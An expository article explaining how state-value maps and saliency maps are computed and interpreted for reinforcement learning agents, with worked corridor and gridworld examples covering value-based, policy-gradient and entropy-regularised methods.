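# Saliency maps and state-value maps for policy-gradient agents

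## Values, policies and the two kinds of map

Researchers use state-value maps and saliency maps to study reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn to act by trial and error. A state-value map covers many situations and colours each by the future reward the agent can expect from it. A saliency map covers a single moment and colours each part of the agent's input, often an image, by its influence on the output of the agent's neural network. Both kinds of map are reputed to work less well for agents that learn by policy gradients, a family of training methods that adjust behaviour directly instead of first learning what each situation is worth.

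### Agents, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent and an environment interact in steps. At each step the agent receives some information about the environment and takes an action. The environment changes in response and returns a number called the reward. For example, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyses a neural network that steers a simulated mouse through randomly generated mazes. The network takes a 64-by-64-pixel image of the maze from above as input and selects one of five actions. The reward is 10 when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese.

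The state is the full situation of the environment, which here means the layout of the walls and the positions of the mouse and the cheese. The observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. For this mouse the two are nearly the same, because the image shows the whole maze. They differ more when the agent sees less of the environment. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a maze agent that sees only what is in front of it. An image of a door could then come from many places in the maze, and the right action may differ between them.

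A policy, written π(a|s), is a rule that assigns a probability to each action a in a state s. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights so that the agent collects more reward.

"More reward" needs a definition, since an action can pay off much later. The usual measure is the return, the sum of future rewards with each one multiplied by a discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) once per step of delay:

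$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and about 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore favours the shorter route. The discount factor γ also determines how far into the future rewards count. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, while γ = 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

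### Value, action value and advantage

The state value V is the expected return from a state when the agent follows a given policy π:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

"Expected" means averaged over chance, both in the policy's choice of actions and in the environment's response. The action value Q is the expected return from taking one particular action a first and following the policy afterwards:

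$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid a_t = a,\ s_t = s\,]$$

The advantage is the difference between the two:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

An action with a positive advantage is better than what the policy does on average in that state. The advantages in a state always average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

The small π in these formulas is easy to overlook, and it matters a good deal for the maps. A value always belongs to a particular policy. Murphy uses a corridor of five squares in which the agent can move up or down. A run ends when the agent enters either end square. Entering the bottom one pays a reward of 1, and every other move pays nothing. With γ = 0.9, the three squares in between have these values under three different policies:

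| Policy | Upper square | Middle square | Lower square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move down | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Move up or down with equal probability | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Always move up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The corridor is the same in every row, so the change in policy alone reduces the value of the lower square from 1 to 0. Under the equal-probability policy, the action values at the middle square are 0.60 for moving down and 0.15 for moving up, which give advantages of +0.225 and −0.225.

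The top row holds the highest values that any policy can reach in this corridor, called the optimal values, V\*. A map of V\* describes the task and can differ greatly from a map of V for a trained agent's own policy, which describes that agent. During the mouse's training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region of the maze. When Mini and colleagues looked at mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner. A square close to the cheese has a high optimal value, but its value under the mouse's actual policy is zero if the mouse walks from that square to the corner and stays there.

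The discount factor also affects the state-value map. With γ = 1, a detour does not reduce the return, so all three squares of the corridor have an optimal value of 1 and would be the same colour. Murphy notes that in the middle square, an agent with these undiscounted action values has no reason to prefer down to up.

### Three families of agent

Reinforcement learning agents differ in which of these quantities their networks learn, and in how they get from the network's output to an action.

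A value-based agent learns Q. The best-known example is the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes in an observation and outputs an estimated value for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random actions to explore during training. This rule is its policy, so it has no separate policy network. The highest estimate also serves as an estimate of the state's value, V, so anyone with access to the network can get V directly from its outputs.

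A policy-gradient agent learns the policy itself. Its network outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the agent samples its action from them. In REINFORCE, the simplest method of this family, training makes an action more likely when high returns follow it, and the network outputs nothing besides the logits. A policy network and a Q-network for the same maze can therefore both output five numbers, but only the Q-network's are predictions in units of reward. A logit of 3 for "left" means only that the agent is more likely to choose left than an action with a logit of 2, not that going left is worth 3.

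An actor-critic agent is a policy-gradient agent with a value estimator added. The actor is the policy. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the critic as an approximation of the state value under that policy, trained by reducing the squared error between its predictions and targets computed from observed returns or from its own later estimates. The critic usually supplies a baseline, which is subtracted from the return during training to reduce noise. Actor and critic often share most of one network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained video-game agents whose final layer had one output per action for the policy and one more for the value. The value output plays no direct part in choosing the action, so deleting it after training would not change how the agent plays.

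| Family | What the network outputs | What determines the action | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based | One action value Q per action | The highest Q | Q-learning, DQN |
| Policy-gradient without a critic | Action probabilities, by way of logits | A draw from the probabilities | REINFORCE |
| Actor-critic | Action probabilities and a value estimate | A draw from the probabilities | A2C, PPO |

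The critic does not always estimate V. In the list of popular methods in Murphy's overview, A2C learns a policy and V, while PPO, the method used to train the mouse, learns a policy and the advantage. DDPG and soft actor-critic, two methods common in robot control, learn a policy and Q. Of the policy-based methods on the list, REINFORCE is the only one that learns a policy alone. So a "policy-gradient agent" often had some estimate of value during training.

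### Two maps of one maze

To draw a state-value map of the mouse's maze, one keeps the walls and the cheese in place, imagines the mouse on each open square in turn, and colours that square by V, the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there. If γ is 0.99 and the mouse always takes the shortest path, the square next to the cheese has a value of 10, a square 11 steps away has about 9.0, and one 51 steps away has about 6.0. The colour fades with walking distance, not straight-line distance, so a square just across a wall from the cheese can be among the palest in the maze.

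Even this map covers only some of the possible states. Changing the walls or moving the cheese would require a new map.

A saliency map of the same maze starts from one image, with the mouse on one square, and is meant to show which parts of that image a chosen network output depends on. One way to make the map is to blur or cover a small patch of the image, run the network again, and record how much the output changes. Repeating this across the image gives a number for each patch. Other methods compute such numbers without altering the image. If the mouse is at a fork and the network is using the cheese's location, the patch containing the cheese should be bright, and the walls that determine which branch leads to it might be too.

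The maze image shows every square from above, so one could lay either map over it, and the two are easy to confuse. On the state-value map, the colour of an empty stretch of corridor far from the mouse shows the return the mouse could expect if it were standing there. On the saliency map, the colour of the same stretch shows the effect on the network's output of altering those pixels, with the mouse where it is now. A square can therefore be bright on one map and blank on the other. The maps would hardly be confused for Murphy's agent, which sees only what is in front of it, because the value map would cover the maze's floor plan and the saliency map would cover the agent's current view.

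A saliency map also depends on which output it explains. Greydanus and colleagues made two saliency maps for each frame of a game, one for the actor and one for the critic. The actor's map is meant to show the information the policy uses to select an action, and the critic's map the information used to estimate value. The critic's map is still a saliency map because it shows what affects the value estimate, not whether the estimate is high or low.

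*A nonlinear hidden layer enables actor-critic agents to learn multiple paired association* (2021) includes a state-value map for a policy-gradient agent in a maze, whose critic and actor were both simulated neurons. The map divides the maze into a 15 by 15 grid and colours each cell by the critic's average activity while the agent was there. A companion map uses arrows to show the actor's average movement. Mini and colleagues instead coloured each square of a maze by how readily the policy travels to it from the start, using an average of the action probabilities along the path. Their map covers the same squares as a value map would, but its colours are calculated without reward.

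A saliency map can also be made for an input that is a short list of numbers rather than an image, in which case it scores each number. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) applies Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit, to small grid worlds, where the input can be as simple as an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate. It separately calculates how much each coordinate influences the agent's behaviour, the return the agent actually gets, and the agent's prediction of that return. In one five-state grid, the x-coordinate had twice as much influence on expected return as the y-coordinate.

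Saliency maps have been studied more than state-value maps. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted them by what they explain. The survey includes 32 works on saliency maps, which it classes as explanations of single actions. It classes displays of the value function as explanations of whole policies, in a group of visual tools that has only 10 works, several of which show other things.

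### The claim about policy-gradient agents

A common claim is that such maps are easy to make for value-based agents in small environments and hard to make for policy-gradient agents in complex ones. Typical cases make this plausible. A Q-learning agent in a grid world can keep a table with a number for every square and action, so drawing the value map only requires colouring in the table. A policy-gradient agent that controls a robot from camera images may output only movements, and it has too many states to list.

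But these two cases differ in both the training algorithm and the environment, so comparing them does not show which difference causes the trouble. Changing one at a time is more informative. A REINFORCE agent in Murphy's corridor outputs no values, but the corridor has only three starting squares, so we can estimate their values by running the agent from each one many times and averaging the returns. A DQN agent playing a video game outputs action values for every frame, but the game has far too many states to fit on a page, so someone has to choose which to show. Actor-critic agents further complicate the claim about algorithms, since they learn by policy gradients and many of them also output values.

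The two kinds of map also need not become difficult in the same circumstances. Computing a saliency map takes one observation and one network output, which a policy network can supply, regardless of how many states the environment has. Interpreting the map is harder, and value-based agents present a difficulty of their own. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that each output of a value-based network reflects both how good the current state is and how good the particular action is. If covering a patch of the image lowers the output for "left", the patch may have mattered to the choice of left over right, or covering it may have lowered the outputs for all actions by the same amount.

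## How a state-value map is drawn for a small environment

In a small environment with known rules, one can calculate the value of every state exactly by writing a Bellman equation for each state and solving the equations together. Each equation expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can come next. Colouring each cell by the value of its state then produces the map.

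### From states to equations

The example environment is a corridor of four cells with a goal at its right end. Cell 1 is next to the goal, and cell 4 is against a wall at the left end. The agent can move left or right, and a move into the wall leaves it where it is. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other move gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

Only the agent's position can change, so the list has four states plus the goal. No reward can follow once a run has ended, so the goal itself has a value of zero. For the other states, Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, write the Bellman equation as

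$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s',r} p(s',r|s,a)\,[\,r + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\,]$$

Here s′ is the next state, and p(s′,r|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′ with reward r. For each possible outcome of the next step, the equation adds the reward to the discounted value of s′, then averages these sums, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

If the policy always moves right, each cell has only one possible outcome and there is nothing to average:

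- V(1) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1
- V(2) = 0 + 0.9 × V(1) = 0.9
- V(3) = 0 + 0.9 × V(2) = 0.81
- V(4) = 0 + 0.9 × V(3) = 0.729

These can be solved one after another, starting at the goal. That no longer works if the policy moves left or right with equal probability, because each cell's value then depends on the cells on both sides of it:

- V(1) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.45 × V(2)
- V(2) = 0.45 × V(1) + 0.45 × V(3)
- V(3) = 0.45 × V(2) + 0.45 × V(4)
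- V(4) = 0.45 × V(3) + 0.45 × V(4)

The factor 0.45 is the probability of the move, 0.5, times the discount factor. The four linear equations have four unknowns and only one solution, which is about 0.71, 0.47, 0.34 and 0.27 for cells 1 to 4. For larger grids, a computer solves the equations in matrix form. *GridWorld, Policy Evaluation, Monte Carlo, and TD Control* (2025), a student project with published code, fills in one row of the matrix per state and passes the system to a standard solver.

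These equations depend on the policy only through its action probabilities, so in a corridor like this one, a value map takes no more work to draw for a policy-gradient agent than for a value-based one.

### Solving by repeated sweeps

The other way to solve the equations is to start with a guess, usually zero everywhere, and improve it in repeated sweeps. Each sweep replaces every state's value with the right-hand side of its equation, using the current guesses for the other states. The sweeps stop once the largest change falls below a chosen threshold. Sutton and Barto note that the values converge to the true ones if the discount factor is below 1, or if the policy is certain to end the run from every state.

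For the policy that always moves right, the sweeps go as follows:

| Sweep | Cell 4 | Cell 3 | Cell 2 | Cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

A fifth sweep changes nothing. Value spreads from the goal by one cell per sweep, so a map drawn after two sweeps would leave cells 3 and 4 blank even though the agent reaches the goal from both. Hahsler's *Gridworlds in Package pomdp* shows the same effect in a 6-by-9 maze, where the colour extends up to five squares from the goal after five sweeps. In the table, each sweep uses only values from the previous sweep. Overwriting values during a sweep is usually faster, but the number of sweeps then depends on the order in which cells are updated. A sweep from cell 1 to cell 4 finishes the corridor in one pass.

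The sweep gives the optimal values V\* if it uses the highest result among the actions in each state instead of averaging over the policy's actions. This is value iteration, the method used for Hahsler's maze. In the corridor it gives the same four numbers, because always moving right is the best policy there.

The last step is to put the values back into the layout of the environment and choose colours. The goal cell's value is zero by definition, so on a strict map the palest cell is right beside the darkest one. The student project sets the goal's value to its reward instead, which looks more natural. But its code also gives that reward on entry, so under its rule cell 1 of the corridor would have a value of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The order of the colours would stay the same, but the numbers would no longer be expected returns. So that maps can be compared, Hahsler uses the same colour limits,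 0 and 2, for every frame of an animation, which keeps each shade tied to one value.

### Sutton and Barto's 5 by 5 grid

A well-known example of such a map is a grid of 25 cells in Sutton and Barto's chapter. The agent can move north, south, east or west. A move off the grid leaves it in place and gives a reward of −1. Any action in A, a cell in the top row, gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to A′, at the bottom of the same column. Any action in B, also in the top row, gives a reward of 5 and moves the agent to B′, two rows below B. All other moves give a reward of 0. No goal ends the run, so the agent can collect the rewards at A and B repeatedly.

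With a discount factor of 0.9 and a policy that picks all four directions with equal probability, the values are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3.3 | 8.8 (A) | 4.4 | 5.3 (B) | 1.5 |
| Row 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Row 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 (B′) | −0.4 |
| Row 4 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Row 5 | −1.9 | −1.3 (A′) | −1.2 | −1.4 | −2.0 |

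Readers can check any cell against its neighbours. The four cells around the centre have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.75. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.675, which rounds to the 0.7 in the table. *Gridworld*, an interactive version of the example, shows this calculation for any cell the user clicks.

A has the highest value on the map, but that value is lower than its immediate reward of 10 because the agent is moved from A to A′. A′ is on the bottom edge, where a random policy often runs into the boundary, and its value is −1.3. The value of A is 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8. B has a higher value than its immediate reward of 5 because B′ has a positive value. The agent may also hit an edge from B′, but the chance of reaching A or B outweighs that risk. The value of B is 5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 5.36, slightly above the printed 5.3 because the 0.4 is rounded.

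Under the optimal policy for the same grid, the value of A rises to 24.4, because the agent walks the four cells from A′ straight back up to A and collects 10 every five steps. The value of B rises to 19.4, and the lowest value, in the bottom right corner, is 11.7. B is a second peak under the random policy, but on the optimal map it is part of the slope leading up to A. The cell to its left has a higher value, 22.0, because it is one step from A.

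### Reading the map off a Q-table

Everything so far assumes that someone knows the rules of the environment and solves the equations. A Q-learning agent does not need the rules. It keeps a table with one row per state and one column per action, and after each step it adjusts one entry:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,y - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards its target y, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state. With enough experience of every entry, the table for the four-cell corridor would end up like this:

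| Cell | Q for left | Q for right | Colour | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | → |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 | → |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.81 | 0.81 | → |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.729 | → |

The largest number in each row determines the colour of the corresponding cell, and the arrow shows the action that number belongs to. Training already produces all the numbers the map needs.

Pierré's *Frozenlake benchmark*, a tutorial for the Gymnasium software library, draws a state-value map for an agent that crosses a frozen lake from the top left corner to a treasure in the bottom right, avoiding holes. The code takes the largest entry in each row of the agent's table of action values, which has one row per tile. It arranges these entries in a square and prints an arrow on each tile for the action with the largest value. It leaves out the arrow where the largest entry is still zero. "Left"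 is the first action in the table, so otherwise every tile about which the agent had learned nothing would show an arrow pointing left.

### Errors that remain

Blank tiles are the most visible weakness of a map drawn from a Q-table. Q-learning is certain to reach the optimal values only if the agent keeps updating every combination of state and action, but an agent that has found a good route tends to repeat it. Pierré's agent took a random action one time in ten, yet tiles far from the start still received fewer visits as the lake grew. Learning took about 300 runs on a lake of 7 by 7 tiles, 800 on 9 by 9 and 1,800 on 11 by 11. A zero on the map can mean either that the tile is worthless or that the agent has hardly explored it. Pierré also averages the tables of 20 separately trained agents before drawing the map. This reduces the effect of chance, but a tile that only half of the agents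 explored will look paler than it would on those agents' own maps.

Another error comes from the maximum in the update rule. Suppose all actions in a state are worth zero and the agent's estimates have small random errors in both directions. The largest estimate will then usually be above zero. The update passes this overestimate on to the preceding state, where taking the maximum can add to it.

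*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) shows how large the overestimate can get, using a simulated roulette table. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or walk away for $0. Walking away is the best choice, so the state's optimal value is zero. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, with a discount factor of 0.95, Q-learning valued all the bets at between $22.63 and $22.67. A learning rate that shrank more slowly reduced this to about $9.60. On a map, this state would be much too dark and its arrow would point to a bet.

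Van Hasselt corrects this by keeping two tables trained on separate experience. The method chooses the action with the highest value in one table and reads that action's value from the other, so a chance overestimate in the first table no longer inflates the result. This removed most of the overestimation in the roulette test, though the method can also give values that are too low. Roulette is an extreme case, with many actions and very noisy rewards. Random errors of this kind do not arise in the four-cell corridor, because the same move always has the same result.

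Even a perfectly accurate Q-table gives a map of V\*, not of the returns the agent actually gets. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a grid in which the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The Q-learning agent learns the optimal values, so a cell on the edge that is five steps from the goal gets a value of −5. But the agent still takes a random action one time in ten and sometimes falls, so its average return from that cell is lower. Sarsa, a related method, updates its values using the action the agent takes next instead of the best one, so its values include the risk of falling and it learns a longer path away from the cliff.

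### Two continuous dimensions

A map can also cover states that vary continuously, where there are no separate cells to colour. Sutton and Barto give the example of a golf hole, where the state is the position of the ball and each stroke gives a reward of −1. For a player who uses only a putter, the value is −1 everywhere on the green and drops by 1 at each contour line farther out, down to −6 at the tee. The map can be drawn directly over the course because the ball is at rest before every stroke, so its position is the whole state.

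If an object in the environment moves, the map needs an axis for velocity as well as position. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of the slope on the right. At the steepest point, gravity slows the car 2.5 times as strongly as full throttle can speed it up, so the car must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The reward is -1 for each step until it reaches the top. The map has position on one axis and velocity on the other, so every state has its own point. Position alone would not be enough, because a car at the bottom of the valley may be moving quickly towards the goal or standing still, and these states have different values. A pendulum can be mapped in the same way by its angle and its speed of rotation.

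There are now infinitely many states, so a table cannot have a row for each. Sutton and Barto's agent, trained with a form of Sarsa, covers the plane of positions and velocities with eight overlapping grids. Each tile has an adjustable weight for every action, and the estimate of Q is the sum of the weights of the eight tiles that contain the current state. To draw the map, one computes the largest Q across actions at regularly spaced points. A 50 by 50 lattice takes only 2,500 evaluations.

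Neighbouring states share tiles, so an update at one point also changes the colour of nearby points that the car has never visited. Points farther away keep their starting value of zero, which is too optimistic in this problem because every state has a negative value. After 428 steps the car had swung back and forth in the valley without reaching the goal, and the states it had visited most looked worse than those it had never visited. On Pierré's frozen lake, the same starting value makes unexplored squares look worthless.

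### What made these maps easy

None of these examples needed much ingenuity, and the reasons have little to do with the way the agent was trained. The environments met five conditions:

- They had few states, or few enough points to evaluate. Sweeps can handle millions of states, but Sutton and Barto put the number of positions in backgammon at about 10²⁰. At a million updates per second, one sweep through them would take some three million years.
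- Someone could list all the states and knew what each action would do in them. Without known rules, the values have to come from experience, for example from repeated runs of the agent.
- Two natural axes were enough. They need not be directions in space: in another of Sutton and Barto's examples, a firm rents out cars at two locations, and the axes are the number of cars at each. A third location would already require a choice of which two to show.
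- The agent observed the full state. If the agent in the 5 by 5 grid could sense only whether it was next to an edge, all nine inner cells would look the same to it, although their values under the random policy run from 3.0 down to −0.6. An observer who knows the agent's position could still draw the map, but the agent could not learn those nine values from its current observation alone.
- The goal, or the source of reward, stayed in one place. If a goal could be in any of 25 cells, the grid would need 25 maps, one for each position.

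## What a policy-gradient agent learns about value

When a policy-gradient agent has learned the four-cell corridor, its network outputs two logits per cell, one for left and one for right. It has no table of action values to plot. Returns shaped the logits during training, but whether we can read values from them depends on the training objective and on whether the agent also has a critic.

### The policy gradient

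Policy-gradient training changes the weights of the policy network, written θ, in the direction that increases the expected return fastest. Let x be one complete run, P(x) its probability under the current policy and G(x) its return. The expected return is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_x P_\theta(x)\,G(x)$$

Changing the weights changes how probable a run is, but not its return. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

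$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_x P_\theta(x)\,G(x)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G(x)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(x)\,]$$

This is an average over runs, which the agent can estimate by sampling. The logarithm of P(x) is a sum with one term for the starting state, one for each action and one for each change of state. Only the action terms, log π(a|s), contain θ. The others vanish from the gradient, which is why the agent does not need to know the environment's rules. An action also cannot affect rewards that came before it, so on average those rewards contribute nothing to that action's term. This leaves

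$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

Each action becomes more or less likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Most implementations leave out the factor γᵗ. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues, 2016) explains that this factor gives little weight to states that take a long time to reach, which can hurt performance.

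The return G_t is a noisy sample of Q(s_t, a_t), so the exact gradient contains the current policy's action values. *The Landscape of Reinforcement Learning*, a set of study notes, concludes that REINFORCE and actor-critic methods both use a value function and differ only in how accurately they estimate it. REINFORCE uses each sampled return once and then discards it.

### Why a poor baseline does not spoil the gradient

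Sampled returns vary a lot from run to run, so most methods subtract a baseline b(s) from them. A baseline that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because its average contribution in any state is

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,b(s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a|s) = b(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a|s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. If the baseline differed between actions, b(s) could not be moved outside the sum. The result also holds for continuous states and actions. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves it as a lemma for a PPO agent that controls an elastic beam.

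Cell 2 of the corridor shows the effect in numbers. If the policy moves left or right with equal probability, Q is 0.64 for right and 0.30 for left, and V is 0.47. For the logit of "right", the gradient of log π is +0.5 when the agent moves right and −0.5 when it moves left. Multiplying this by Q minus the baseline gives the change in that logit, apart from the learning rate:

| Baseline | Change after moving right | Change after moving left | Average |
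|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | +0.32 | −0.15 | +0.085 |
| 0.47 (the true V) | +0.085 | +0.085 | +0.085 |
| 10 (a very bad critic) | −4.68 | +4.85 | +0.085 |

The average update is the same in every row. With the true value as baseline, either move gives exactly the right update. With a baseline of 10, moving right makes the agent less likely to move right again, and only the slightly larger correction after moving left makes up for it. An agent with that baseline would need a great many samples to distinguish the average update from the noise.

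A critic used only as a baseline can be badly wrong without changing what the agent learns on average, and REINFORCE can train with no critic at all. So good play is no evidence that the critic's value map is accurate.

### When critic errors do bias training

In most actor-critic methods the critic does more than supply a baseline. It also stands in for the part of the return that the agent has not yet observed. The simplest such estimate of the advantage uses one step of real reward:

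$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Errors in the last term cancel because it is a baseline, but errors in V(s_{t+1}) do not, because the next state depends on the action. Suppose the critic overestimates cell 3 by 0.5 and is right about every other cell. Moving left from cell 2 then appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.84, or about 0.75, which is more than the 0.64 for moving right. The agent would learn to move away from the goal, however many runs it averaged over. The same error in the value of cell 2 would not have this effect on the agent's choice in cell 2.

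PPO usually combines many of these one-step estimates through generalised advantage estimation:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0, only the one-step estimate remains. At λ = 1, all predictions for later states cancel and the sum reduces to G_t − V(s_t), so the critic again serves only as a baseline. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, the prediction for the next state has a weight of about 0.05, and predictions for later states have even smaller weights. Errors in these predictions still bias the update, but much less than in the one-step case.

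*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) also distinguishes between the noise a critic can remove and the bias its errors can add to the actor's updates when the advantages rely on its predictions. *EVPO* (2026), a study of language-model training, made a fully trained critic less accurate by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to its outputs, and the agent learned less well as a result. For scale, the average size of a state's value was about 0.5.

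### A policy does not determine values

If the agent has no critic, only the policy network remains after training. Its outputs do not determine the values, even in the corridor. Multiplying the reward at the goal by 100 does not change the best policy, which is to move right in every cell, but it raises the values of cells 1 to 4 from 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 to 100, 90, 81 and 72.9. Someone who had only the policy could not tell which corridor it came from.

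The logits do not help either. Logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do logits of 102 and 101, because the softmax function depends only on the differences between logits. The network could add a different constant to all the logits in each cell without changing the agent's behaviour. A map that coloured each cell by its highest logit would show these arbitrary constants along with any real information.

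Scaling the reward preserves the order of the colours, but some other changes can reorder them without changing the best policy. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that the best policy stays the same if every move from s to s′ earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of a run. The extra rewards along a run cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, so the value of each state s falls by Φ(s) under every policy.

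If Φ is set equal to the corridor's optimal values, moving right gives a reward of exactly 0 in every cell, including on entry to the goal, and moving left gives a reward between −0.19 and −0.07. Always moving right is still the best policy, but every cell has an optimal value of zero, so the map is blank. Another choice of Φ would make cell 4, the farthest from the goal, the darkest.

A table of optimal action values leaves much less uncertainty about the reward function. In the original corridor, Q for moving right from cell 2 is 0.9 and the best Q in cell 1 is 1, so the reward for that move must be 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, in general, action values determine the reward function except for changes that average out over the possible next states, while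 an optimal policy is compatible with a much wider range of rewards.

This argument concerns the outputs of a policy network. Its hidden layers may still carry information about value, which researchers can look for with probes.

### The exception: entropy-regularised learning

Some methods reward the agent for keeping its choices varied. At each step they add a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness that is zero when the policy always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The number τ is the temperature. With this bonus the best policy no longer puts all its probability on one action. It has the form

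$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad \tau \log \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here V includes the entropy bonuses from the current step onwards, and Q includes those from the next step onwards. The log-probabilities now have units of reward. For the corridor with τ = 0.1, solving the equations gives:

| Cell | Probability of moving right | V, including entropy bonuses |
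|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

In cell 2, τ log π is −0.026 for right and −0.147 for left, so moving right is worth 0.12 more than moving left. This difference can be calculated from the policy alone. The policy also depends on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying them by 100 while keeping τ at 0.1 would make the agent move right almost every time.

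The policy still does not determine V. The action values in cell 2 are 0.92 and 0.80, but 100.92 and 100.80 would give the same probabilities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any choice of state values, exactly one reward function makes that policy optimal with those values. They also explain this by counting. The corridor has eight rewards, one for each of two actions in four cells. The policy has only four independent numbers, since the two probabilities in each cell add up to 1. That leaves four numbers undetermined, which are the values of the four cells. For example, a reward of τ log π(a|s) for each action gives the policy in the table and a value of zero in every cell.

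Knowing the rewards removes this freedom. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under the optimal policy

$$V(s) = r(s,a) - \tau \log \pi(a|s) + \gamma V(s')$$

holds for every action, not just the most likely one. Applying the equation repeatedly along a run until it ends, where the value is zero, gives the value of the starting state. From cell 2, two moves to the right give 0.026 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.020), or 0.94, as in the table. A run that first goes left to cell 3 and then turns round gives 0.94 as well. In an environment without chance, a single run of any kind is enough. If the next state is partly random, the equation holds only for the average over next states.

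The resulting map differs slightly from an ordinary value map because the entropy bonus counts as reward. Cell 1 has a value of 1.02, although no run in the corridor can earn more than 1 without the bonus.

Several papers used this relationship to connect policy gradients with soft Q-learning, a form of Q-learning that includes the entropy bonus. O'Donoghue and colleagues showed that once policy-gradient training with an entropy bonus converges, the logits equal the action values divided by the temperature, plus a constant for each state. This result is exact only if the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action, so it is an approximation for neural networks.

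Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, compared the training updates of the two methods. They used a Q-network's outputs, divided by τ, as logits and calculated the gradient of the network's squared error. This gradient is exactly the sum of a policy-gradient term and a term that corrects the estimate of V, which are the two updates of an actor-critic method. Richemond (2017), in *A short variational proof of equivalence*, gave a shorter proof that is rigorous for problems with a single decision and heuristic in general.

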